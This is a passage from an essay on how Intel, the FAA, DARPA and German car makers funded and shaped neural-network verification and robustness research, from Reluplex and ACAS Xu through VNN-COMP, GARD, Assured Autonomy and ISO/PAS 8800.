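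These results also depended on the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic. For speed, Reluplex used rounded decimals instead of exact fractions. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks did not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### Local robustness as a second experiment

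Katz and colleagues turned to adversarial robustness only after the ten aircraft properties, introducing it as "another class of properties that we tested". They tested one network at five arbitrarily chosen points, checking each point at five distances, with δ from 0.01 to 0.1. The network was locally robust at every distance for three of the points, and for the other two it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

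Proofs took much longer as δ grew. At the fifth point, the solver needed six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. It found counterexamples faster, in about twenty minutes at most. Kuper notes that researchers already had quick ways to find adversarial examples, so the solver was useful mainly for proving that there were none.

Proving global robustness requires two copies of the network, which for an aircraft network would have meant 600 ReLUs instead of 300. It also requires searching all the inputs instead of a small region around one point. Katz and colleagues managed to prove it only for small networks.

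Robustness was one of the reasons for the work in "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks". The introduction mentions slight perturbations as a source of unexpected behaviour and argues that formal guarantees are urgently needed. But the abstract presents the aircraft system as the test and does not mention robustness. Stanford Engineering also explained the tool with a question about an intruding aircraft coming from the right, and listed defence against malicious inputs among possible future uses.

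### What Intel and the FAA contributed

Katz and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in February 2017. In a version from that May, they state that a grant from Intel partially supported the work, and they thank Neal Suchy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kuper of Intel and Tim King of Google for "valuable comments and support". On 31 May, Kuper wrote that her group at Intel Labs had begun sponsoring and collaborating with the Stanford team "a few months ago".

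This could mean any time from about January to March, so the grant may have begun shortly before or shortly after the first version appeared. Either way, the aircraft system and the reason for verifying it already existed. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the Stanford researchers, had been publishing on collision avoidance since at least 2011, and was among those who proposed the neural network in 2016 and warned about certifying it. His Stanford colleagues in computer science specialised in automated proof. They had very probably designed the algorithm and run many of the experiments, which took days of computing, before Intel's money could have made much difference. Intel therefore did not choose the aircraft problem, although it may have helped the team to finish and revise the paper.

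Intel had more opportunity to influence what came next. Kuper wanted the next version of the tool to run faster and to handle other activation functions and, eventually, the convolutional networks common in image recognition. She also invited readers to suggest networks from safety-critical systems. Two Intel researchers and four from Stanford then wrote *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), which begins with autonomous driving and flight control. Intel's stated aims concerned the kinds of network the tool could handle and did not favour local robustness over other properties. They may have favoured it indirectly, because local robustness is one of the few properties that anyone can write down for image networks.

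The FAA's part is less clear, because Katz and colleagues do not mention an FAA grant, and "support" could mean money, information or encouragement. The agency later became a named funder of Marabou, Reluplex's successor. Its largest contribution to Reluplex was probably the collision-avoidance programme, which gave the researchers a realistic problem and experts who understood it. Three of the five people who wrote the 2016 proposal worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do much of their research for the US government. Public money therefore probably helped to create the test system, although that money isn't listed in the acknowledgment for Reluplex.

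### A test that others could reuse

Katz and colleagues published their program and experiments online, so anyone with a new method could try it on the same networks and compare running times. Bak and Tran (2022) write in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that the system inspired a significant body of research on verification.

They also point out that most of this research dealt with "open-loop" properties, which concern a single piece of advice. In flight, the aircraft follows the advice, the situation changes, and the network advises again. A "closed-loop" analysis has to cover this whole sequence. A network could satisfy all ten of the 2017 properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. Katz and colleagues knew this, and suggested combining their method with others to check whether following the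 advice prevents collisions. Five years later, Bak and Tran concluded that the compressed system was unsafe. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed a set of properties to make closed-loop analysis a standard test as well.

The open-loop version was already part of a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers founded in 2020 to compare their programs on equal terms. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The organisers group related questions into benchmarks and give every benchmark in a track equal weight, however many questions it contains.

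The competition has been growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 programs, 24 main benchmarks and six extended ones.

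α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in 2026 with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. When those ranges are too wide to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

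ACAS Xu is still in the main track, with the original ten properties, but it has become easy. It now has 186 problems, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks, and each problem has a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a French program called PyRAT solved all of them, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. Six other programs solved at least 95%. Some researchers have responded by making the old problems harder. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites ACAS Xu and other familiar networks so that they give the same outputs but fewer of their ReLUs stay on or off throughout the region being checked.

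The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it, but some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, and a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered only 38 of 60 deliberately varied questions about much smaller image networks trained to be robust, and no other program answered more. No program proved any property of three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, although α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 cases.

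The verification programs can be wrong. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once.

### How much of the competition is local robustness

Ladner and colleagues do not classify the benchmarks by property, but we can count those in the main track by property from their proposers' descriptions.

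| What the questions test | Benchmarks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness of image classifiers and object detectors | 8 | 975 |
| Robustness to other changes, such as camera movement or rewording | 3 | 1,252 |
| Properties of a particular task or control system | 7 | 622 |
| A mixture of robustness and other properties | 2 | 182 |
| Artificial problems for testing or comparing verification programs | 3 | 192 |
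| No description available | 1 | 150 |

Local robustness in the strict sense makes up a third of the benchmarks and 29% of the questions. Including the second row raises these shares to 46% and 66%. Most of the added questions are the 1,080 in a single benchmark about sentences. Every benchmark counts equally in the scores, so the share of benchmarks is a better measure of what a team gains by working on robustness.

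Of the seven task benchmarks, one tests whether predicted settings for a power grid keep it within its physical limits, another whether a controller for a small drone remains stable, and a third whether a database component's estimates stay within a set error. All seven, like the original aircraft properties, needed someone who knew the application to write the specification.

Until recently, researchers also had to work around the competition's file format. Version 1 of VNN-LIB, the language for writing properties, suited local robustness very well, because local robustness needs only a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. It could not describe a comparison between two runs of the same network, which global robustness requires. It also had no trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark has the relevant physical equations built into the network itself. The network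 in a benchmark on aircraft taxiing was also altered to fit the format. Version 2, introduced in 2026, allows properties that involve several networks or several runs of one. Two of the new benchmarks in the extended track use it for questions derived from ACAS Xu.

The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the competition's computing in 2026. The organisers also acknowledge research funding from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation. But the participants vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of them vote for it. Researchers who build verification programs proposed seven of the eight local robustness benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed four of these. Funders may have influenced the researchers' interests earlier, but in the competition the researchers set these problems for one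 another.

Among the main-track benchmarks whose origin is described, only one came from a company. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft systems maker, submitted networks that estimate how much longer a component will last, hoping to bring verification researchers closer to the industry's certification problems. Besides local robustness, the benchmark covered two other kinds of property. When certain measurements shift in one direction, the estimate must move in a consistent direction, and when the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimated lifetime must lie in an expected range. Seven programs solved all 62 of the benchmark's verification problems.

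## What defence programmes asked for and how they scored it

Researchers thanked DARPA in their work on Marabou and on the verification competition, but those acknowledgments do not show what the agency wanted for its money. Its programme documents are much more specific. Two programmes that DARPA announced between 2017 and 2019 dealt directly with machine learning safety. Assured Autonomy was about whether a whole vehicle stays safe when some of its parts have learned their behaviour from data. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was about adversarial examples and other ways to fool a network. DARPA scored the GARD teams with two formulas.

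### Assured Autonomy

Neema (2017) began *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for possible applicants, with the demands of testing. He cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that conventional testing of a self-driving car would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The Pentagon had said in its 2015 test strategy that testing every state and every input of an autonomous system was unachievable.

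Engineers usually justify a safety-critical system with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence comes from tests, simulations and proofs about a model of the design. Neema gave an electronic brake that a driver operates by hand as an example of a system that suits this method. The method fails when a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns from experience decide when to brake, because engineers cannot predict the behaviour of the learned parts well enough.

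Neema proposed "continual assurance", in which software keeps checking the safety argument while the vehicle operates. A proof about a learned component holds only under certain conditions, such as the camera seeing scenes like those in the training data, and he called such a proof "conditional evidence". An onboard monitor would check the conditions, and a guard would step in if they failed. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's test office, defines the aim as assurance of a system's "safety and functional correctness", which covers much more than how the system responds to small changes in input.

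DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools for building and verifying systems with learned parts. Teams would prove that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does, and run simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered learning methods that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect that conditions have moved away from the training data.
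- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases in a formal language, so that a computer could re-evaluate them during operation.
- Integration and experimentation covered the vehicles. DARPA expected to choose two kinds, to show that the methods did not depend on one setting, and barred their suppliers from the other three areas.

Neema also gave targets for each phase, which he labelled as illustrations.

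| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the verified system | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20, with 1–2 learned components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
| Monitors' use of computing resources | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth of that | a hundredth | a thousandth |

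The dimensions are the quantities that describe the system's state, such as its position and speed. By the last phase, a team would need only 10 to 100 physical trials where it had once needed tens of thousands. None of the four measures concerns how far an input can change before a network's answer changes. A team could in principle have met them with any safety property, and Neema asked applicants to propose further measures. The vehicle suppliers were to set the challenges, so the verification teams could not freely choose their problems.

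To illustrate a possible challenge, he described an imaginary autonomous ship that had to avoid collisions and trail another vessel. In the first phase, the ship would learn to recognise objects and to infer how other ships would behave under COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In the second, it would learn the other vessel's evasive tactics and choose how to pursue it. In the third, it would learn how both vessels move. The teams would first have to argue that the ship obeyed the collision rules, and later that it trailed the other vessel safely. They would demonstrate the first two phases in simulation and the last on a physical stand-in.

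Experts had already written most of the specification for the ship, as they had for the ACAS Xu aircraft system. The programme did not cover whether the ship should be following the other vessel. In Neema's system diagram, "Goals" appears beside the learned components, next to "Env." for the environment, apparently as an external input. DARPA was paying researchers to check how safely a machine pursues a goal that its operators have chosen.

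### What the Assured Autonomy teams built

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on three vehicles that ended the first phase. On one of them, a small Boeing test aircraft, software from the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies had to follow the centreline while taxiing and avoid obstacles. It steered around an obstacle, and when the camera image became noisy or obscured, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The Berkeley team's monitor detected that the camera was no longer reliable and switched to an action that did not depend on it. Researchers using local robustness verification would instead have tried to prove that the noise could not change the network's output.

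HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle that used laser measurements to tell the ground from obstacles. HRL proved properties of a mathematical model of the learned components, and a monitor measured how far the real vehicle departed from that model. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map, combining what would normally have been several missions into one.

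These tests showed that the methods could run on real machines. DARPA did not compare the results with the targets for dimensions, overhead or trials, so it is unclear how close the teams came to the tenfold increases in scale that Neema had asked for. He said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

Other teams produced general tools. The page for Imperial College London's *Assured Autonomy* project, which DARPA funded from 2018 to 2022, presents a verification program called VENUS. It checks ReLU networks for local robustness and reachability (whether inputs in one set can produce outputs in another). VENUS translates the network into linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has one such variable, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The program saves time by working out which ReLUs depend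 on each other, as the two in the small Reluplex example did, and skipping combinations of on and off states that cannot occur.

Local robustness is therefore half of what VENUS does, but a smaller part of what the Imperial researchers published. Judging by their titles, five of the 12 papers the researchers list are about verifying networks in general, five are about networks that act as agents in an environment, and the other two are about aircraft systems and the repair of wrong labels. The researchers checked the agents against specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the vehicle will always keep its distance" or "it will eventually arrive".

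The earliest of the 12, on agents, appeared at a conference in 2018, and Neema's schedule had the programme starting in May of that year. The researchers had probably begun that work before DARPA's money reached them. DARPA seems to have selected these researchers for their existing interests more than it changed what they studied.

Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a project that focused more on monitoring. Galois, a software company, planned to write monitors in CoPilot, a programming language it had created with NASA. The monitors would detect expected failures and recover from them. If a design assumption proved false during operation, the software would reassess how much assurance remained and either alert the user or change its behaviour. Galois and four universities also planned to generate tests automatically and to train networks in a way that made them provably correct.

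### How GARD scored a defence

GARD was much closer to the research on adversarial examples. DARPA (2019) announced it as an answer to an "acute safety challenge", and gave the example of an altered stop sign that a car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), invited work on theory, on defences and on a testbed for evaluating those defences. The programme was to last four years. Every team that built defences had to cover still images and at least one of sound and video.

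The agency defined its two main scores using four measures of accuracy:

- N is the accuracy of an undefended system that nobody is attacking.
- P is the accuracy of the same system under attack.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, the baseline.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The first score, the Defense Figure of Merit, is

(M − P) / (N − P).

This is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. A perfect defence scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The other score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, is

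(M − P) / (B − P).

The score divides the accuracy the new defence recovers by the accuracy the old one recovers, so a value above 1 means the new defence is better.

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right, and an attack reduces this to 10%. With an existing defence it gets 40% right under attack, and with a new one 58%. Then N = 0.90, P = 0.10, B = 0.40 and M = 0.58. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points and the new defence recovers 48 of them, so the first score is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. The existing defence recovers 30 points, so the second score is 0.48 / 0.30 = 1.6. The table compares these results with DARPA's targets for images.

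| Phase | Target for the first score | Target for the second score | Does the example meet them? | Accuracy under attack needed to meet both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 | above 1.3 | Yes | above 49% |
| 2 | above 0.7 | above 2 | No | above 70% |
| 3 | above 0.95 | above 3 | No | above 100% |

As the last entry shows, no defence in this example could meet the final target for the second score, because even one that recovered all the lost accuracy would score only 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. A score above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss. For sound and video the final target was 100, which requires a baseline that recovers less than 1%, so a team's chance of reaching it depended heavily on how bad the older defence was. DARPA may have expected existing defences to be almost useless for sound and video, since it noted that nobody had yet published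 a physical attack on an audio system or a defence against one.

The agency intended to weigh the targets against computing costs, energy use and the strength of the attack, rather than treat them as simple pass marks. The wording of its call leaves it unclear whether a team had to meet both targets. The call also places the targets "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs, which could mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or only the best one in ten.

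DARPA did anticipate one way of cheating. The difference N − M measures how far a defended system falls short of normal accuracy, and DARPA warned in the call that a weak attack can make a defence look good by this measure. If an attack reduces accuracy only from 90% to 88% and the defence brings it back to 89%, the shortfall is one point. But the defence has recovered only half of the lost accuracy, so it correctly gets 0.5 on the first score. Neither main score counts the accuracy that a defence loses on unaltered inputs, and this loss can be substantial.

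All four quantities are shares of correct answers, so calculating them requires a known right answer for every input. Any driver can give the right answer for a stop sign, but a machine with a badly chosen objective could still get a perfect score. DARPA evaluated its teams twice a year, so each team had scores to improve before the next meeting.

### A baseline that DARPA criticised

DARPA named "the Madry defense" as an example of a baseline. This method, which Mądry and his colleagues published in 2017, trains a model on the most damaging changes to its inputs. DARPA called it promising and powerful because it works against any attack that stays within a fixed distance of the original input. But it complained that the training was slow and protected only against changes under one predetermined measure of distance.

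The second complaint matters because a small black sticker on a white part of a sign changes only a few pixels, but by nearly the full 255-point scale. A defence that tolerates max-norm changes of up to 8 might not withstand it.

GARD therefore asked for more than local robustness. DARPA rejected proposals that defended only against specific attacks, and wanted teams to consider physically altered objects, corrupted training data and attackers who knew little about the system. Every phase was to include at least one test in the physical world. DARPA called common measures of robustness "simplistic" and said they had little to do with security. It planned to test defences in scenarios that specified what an attacker could do and what resources the defender had.

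Justin Gilmer and four colleagues had already made a similar complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that papers on small perturbations rarely described a realistic attacker who would have to stay within those limits. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. GARD's scenarios would answer part of this criticism by tying each test to a particular kind of attacker. But DARPA still compared new defences with one designed for small perturbations, so a team that improved on that defence within the small-perturbation limits had made at least some progress towards a good score.

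Researchers were already studying local robustness before GARD began, which counts against the idea that the programme led them to it. By the time of the call, DARPA already described "a rapidly proliferating field of research" with dozens of attacks and defences. It told applicants to assume a start in December 2019, six years after Szegedy and his colleagues had reported adversarial examples. If the programme influenced what its teams studied, it pushed them away from small changes to digital images and towards stickers, sounds and video.

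### What GARD excluded

The call excluded attacks that steal data, ordinary cybersecurity, methods that only detect attacks, and "general noise robustness". The last exclusion is surprising, because the introduction says that GARD should make systems robust to disturbances in real-world operation. DARPA excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never arise by chance. A team therefore could not build its project around rain, dirt or a faulty sensor, even though these could also cause an accident.

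DARPA also excluded "game theory, AI strategy, agent models" and the general use of AI in adversarial contexts. It said these were broad problems that belonged in other programmes, but it allowed methods from them if they helped solve GARD's problems. The exclusion would probably have ruled out a project on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on game theory, unless the applicants had turned it into a defence against deception.

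The exclusion barred applicants from making an agent's choice of goals the subject of their research, but they could still study how to defend systems that learn by trial and error, make decisions in real time or act with substantial autonomy. The Pentagon also funded AI safety work outside GARD, and some defence money reached early work on value alignment. The call shows what one programme would not fund, but it contains no evidence that DARPA had considered alignment research and rejected it.

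GARD's teams also could not invent new attacks to advance their research and had to rely on published ones. The testbed's builders would add new attacks as they were published. Researchers outside the programme therefore helped decide, without necessarily knowing it, what the defences would have to withstand.

### What GARD left behind

Intel led one of the teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year contract worth several million dollars. They first tried to make object detection more reliable by checking whether detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. A detector might, for example, flag an object that is present in one video frame and missing from the next. Intel had helped fund Reluplex two years before the GARD call, and now it was receiving government money itself. This connection would not show up in a count that treats "industry" and "military" as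 separate sources.

The most reusable product was the testbed. DARPA (2021) announced that researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google had released it to the public. Its central platform, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and that the programme then extended. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study how physical patches affect object detectors. Google contributed a set of defences it knew to be broken so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

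Bruce Draper, who was managing GARD by then, compared this openness with cryptography, where experts improve systems by letting others try to break them. DARPA reported that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. The testbed's influence could reach well beyond the teams DARPA funded, just as ACAS Xu reached researchers without aviation funding. A later version, *Armory-library*, offers the programme's methods to machine learning users in general.

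DARPA's GARD programme was winding down by March 2024. That month, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that some of the programme's tools had gone to the Pentagon's central AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences, some with researchers at Google.

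Neither Turek nor DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, gives the scores that those defences reached, so it is hard to tell whether any team recovered the 95% of lost accuracy that DARPA wanted by the end of the programme. The scoring may have guided the teams for four years, but the clearest public result is the set of tools for evaluating defences listed on that page.

### Agencies and researchers as partners

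In its call for GARD, DARPA praised adversarial training but identified the method's dependence on one measure of distance as a remaining obstacle. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman found the same pattern in other US defence calls and named it the "one small problem" caveat. DARPA also suggested that applicants might take ideas from the immune system and sensory perception. Widder and colleagues found similar appeals to biology elsewhere, including a 2022 call that described primate cognition as "robust to adversarial attacks".

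The study started with 46,175 funding calls in a US government database, of which 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. Discarding other file formats left 7,187 documents. The study used software to search the collection, group calls that recurred from year to year and identify common topics, followed by close reading of selected documents. It uses "mutual enlistment" to mean that an agency draws researchers into military problems, while researchers' promises and current methods shape what the agency asks for.

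In a programme for social scientists, one call changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. Agencies sometimes took up techniques later than academics did. For example, a 2024 call was devoted to generative adversarial networks, which researchers had introduced ten years earlier. Such a delay strengthens the impression that the agency was following academics.

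Mutual enlistment describes GARD well, since DARPA took up a problem that academics had discovered and used as its baseline a defence that academics had built. People also move between DARPA and academia. DARPA's short biography *Dr. Sandeep Neema* credits Neema with conceiving Assured Autonomy, and his own research is on machines under computer control. An official who is also a researcher in the field is likely to know which problems his colleagues consider promising.

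Almost any resemblance between calls and papers would support the argument, which weakens it. If a call came first, the agency could have enlisted the researchers, and if the papers came first, the researchers could have enlisted the agency. Widder and colleagues say their findings are indicative and that they did not aim for a quantitative analysis. They establish that calls and research agendas share language and problems, but do not measure how many researchers would have worked on something else without the money.

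### DARPA's newer assurance calls

DARPA kept asking for assurance after the two programmes, but in different terms. In 2022 its Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, another of Neema's, sought AI that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which software applies explicit rules. In a passage that Widder and colleagues quote, the call defines trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". This definition is closer to the problem of goals than anything GARD scored, because a machine with incomplete instructions has to infer what its operators want.

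A newer programme, SABER, returned to attacks and rewards testers for finding weaknesses efficiently, whereas GARD had rewarded accuracy that a defence restored. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) proposed a team that would try to defeat military AI systems in realistic exercises, first on a ground vehicle and then on a drone. The team's score combines the damage to the system's performance with the time and cost of causing it. After a first experiment to set a baseline, the team should improve its score by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

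Bastian complained that most academic work ignored physically possible attacks and the larger system around a network. DARPA added that researchers usually tested attacks under "relatively pristine" control compared with a battlefield. GARD had called for physical tests and realistic scenarios six years earlier, so this complaint should have been out of date by 2025 if researchers had followed DARPA's preferences closely. An official proposing a new programme has a reason to stress what earlier work left undone, but the complaint still suggests that researchers may only partly change what they study when a large funder asks them to.

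The call that came out in 2026 has almost nothing to do with small perturbations. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* dates it to 10 February. CLARA stands for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, and its aim is to build large systems out of learned and rule-based parts without losing the ability to check them. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defined assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". The system should produce a logical proof of each answer, in a form that a specialist in the subject can follow without knowing logic. His briefing sets these targets for the teams that develop the main methods:

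| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Complete, with an error rate no worse than the best existing system | The same |
| Kinds of AI in one system | At least two, one of them learned and one rule-based | At least three, two of them learned and one rule-based |
| Reliability, including unusual cases | Better than a conventionally built system | The same |
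| Computing time | Polynomial when the system answers questions | Polynomial in training as well |
| Training data | Not measured | Less than existing systems need |

Polynomial time means that the work grows moderately with the size of the problem rather than exponentially. Grosof illustrated the difference with 600 statements that may each be true or false. A complete table of their probabilities would need 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 61,440 numbers (60 × 2¹⁰) are enough.

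One applicant asked whether teams should plan studies with people to show that the explanations were understandable. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) says the agency does not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need ethics approval for such research. The developers can therefore satisfy their own requirement mainly through the form of the explanations, for instance by having each step of a proof unfold into no more than ten others.

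CLARA would let engineers write some human values into a system as rules. Grosof described choosing targets as one military use, and his sample rule forbids targeting anything too close to a school bus. The proof could show that the system had applied the rule, but someone would still have to decide what counts as too close. He listed "robustly follows intent" as a potential future benefit, but none of the programme's measures tests for it.

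## What the car industry paid for

German car makers relied on assurance cases, as DARPA had in Assured Autonomy, but tried the method on a single task, pedestrian detection. Their project, KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), ran from July 2019 to June 2022. They wanted to work out how a manufacturer could argue that a neural network is safe enough for an automated car.

*Safe AI for autonomous driving*, a summary by Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the research, puts the budget at €41 million. The federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million of this, and the partners presumably covered most of the rest. Volkswagen led the 24 partners. The others were Audi, BMW and Opel, five suppliers including Bosch and Continental, seven technology companies including Intel's German subsidiary, and eight universities and research institutes.

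According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the project began as an initiative of the VDA, the German car industry's association. It was also part of the government's AI strategy, which aimed to secure the industry's lead in automated driving. Taxpayers therefore paid nearly half the cost of studying a question the industry had chosen.

### From a weakness to an assurance case

Car safety standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under these standards, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "valid societal moral concepts", according to Schwalbe (2023) in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk from the supplier Continental that draws on the project. An engineer cannot test a network against such concepts directly. The project's researchers called the distance between public expectations and technical requirements the semantic gap. For example,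 "Detect a pedestrian on the road" does not specify how far away the person may be or how much of the body an obstacle may hide.

Their method went from such an expectation to an assurance case in five steps:

1. Engineers write a contract for the network. It lists what the network must guarantee and what it may assume, for instance about the quality of the camera image, and it includes a measurable target.
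2. They look for weaknesses that could make the network break the contract.
3. They choose a metric for each weakness and design a test, with enough suitable data to make the result statistically meaningful.
4. They pick a remedy from a catalogue, such as a different training method or a monitor that runs in the car, and test again. If the remedy does not help enough, they combine it with others or try a new one.
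5. A safety engineer checks the results and enters them in the assurance case. This is a tree with a safety goal at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. It also has to show the remaining risks openly.

In one search for weaknesses, the researchers plotted the size of each pedestrian in a set of test images against how well the network had detected that person. Larger figures were generally easier to detect, but the network detected some of them poorly. These turned out to be people riding bicycles, so the researchers hypothesized that the network had not learned to detect cyclists well enough.

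The score in that plot was intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the box that the network draws around a person matches the correct box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. That counts as a detection if the engineers require an IoU of 0.5, but as a miss if they require 0.7, so they have to justify the threshold as well as report the score.

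The researchers' example of a target for the first step used the "remaining accuracy rate", the share of inputs on which the network is right and its confidence is above a set level, such as 70%. The target was a rate of 95%, with the remaining errors spread equally across all driving scenarios. A network that is right and confident on 950 of 1,000 test images meets the first condition. But if 100 of the images were taken at night and 25 of the 50 failures are among them, the network fails on 25% of the night images and under 3% of the others, so it does not meet the second.

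A rate of 95% would be alarming if the camera worked alone, but in the project's design another component compares the network's results with those of radar and laser sensors and checks whether they make sense over time. The target has to be high enough that the network and this component will very rarely miss the same person.

### Local robustness as one item of evidence

The project sorted its evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses (including local robustness), signs that design measures had worked, and signs that monitors would work on the road.

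fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the contribution of a Munich research institute. Its researchers developed a way to compute the largest change to an input that a network can tolerate while still detecting objects correctly. This is close to the pointwise robustness that Bastani and colleagues had measured for image labels, but for a detector the answer also depends on the IoU threshold. In the example above, a disturbance that moves the box by 10 pixels is tolerable at a threshold of 0.5 and intolerable at 0.7. The institute also worked on fuzz testing, which feeds a network large numbers of automatically varied inputs, on measures of how complete a test dataset is, and on estimates of a network's uncertainty.

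Schwalbe lists twelve safety concerns about networks that interpret camera images. One is brittleness, which covers answers that change from moment to moment as well as sensitivity to perturbations. Six are about data, such as wrong labels or behaviour in rare but critical situations. Formal verification is one of many methods Schwalbe mentions, along with redundant networks that vote on an answer and tools that help people see what a network has learned.

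The project's robustness tests also went beyond small changes. The researchers recommended testing with recorded bad weather and with artificial noise, blur and colour shifts, and showed how a network performed on street scenes with added rain. Heavy rain can alter a large part of an image by far more than the δ in a typical robustness proof. DARPA had excluded general noise from GARD, but car makers had to account for the weather even if no one attacked their systems.

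Combining the evidence was the hardest step. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) tried to turn the safety argument for an object detector into logical formulas and derive the conclusion from them. This was possible in principle if someone supplied a definition of safety and a way to evaluate it. But the deduction failed when the argument involved quantities, which exposed a limit of existing methods for combining degrees of belief from several sources. An assurance case can therefore contain sound tests without validly supporting the conclusion that the car is safe. The project's researchers left this problem for future work, along with the question of how much remaining risk society would accept.

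### From the project to ISO/PAS 8800

One of the project's five parts was devoted to talks with standards bodies and certification authorities, in the hope of reaching an industry-wide consensus. Fraunhofer IAIS announced in 2022 that the project's results would go to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024.

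The project and the standard both trace failures to their causes in the AI system, sort evidence into categories and put it into an assurance argument. However, ISO credits the standard to its committee on electronics in road vehicles and says it combines ideas from earlier documents. One of these was ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle has broken. The project had used a draft of ISO 21448, so some of the resemblance may come from a shared source. The project probably influenced the standard, but it is unclear by how much.

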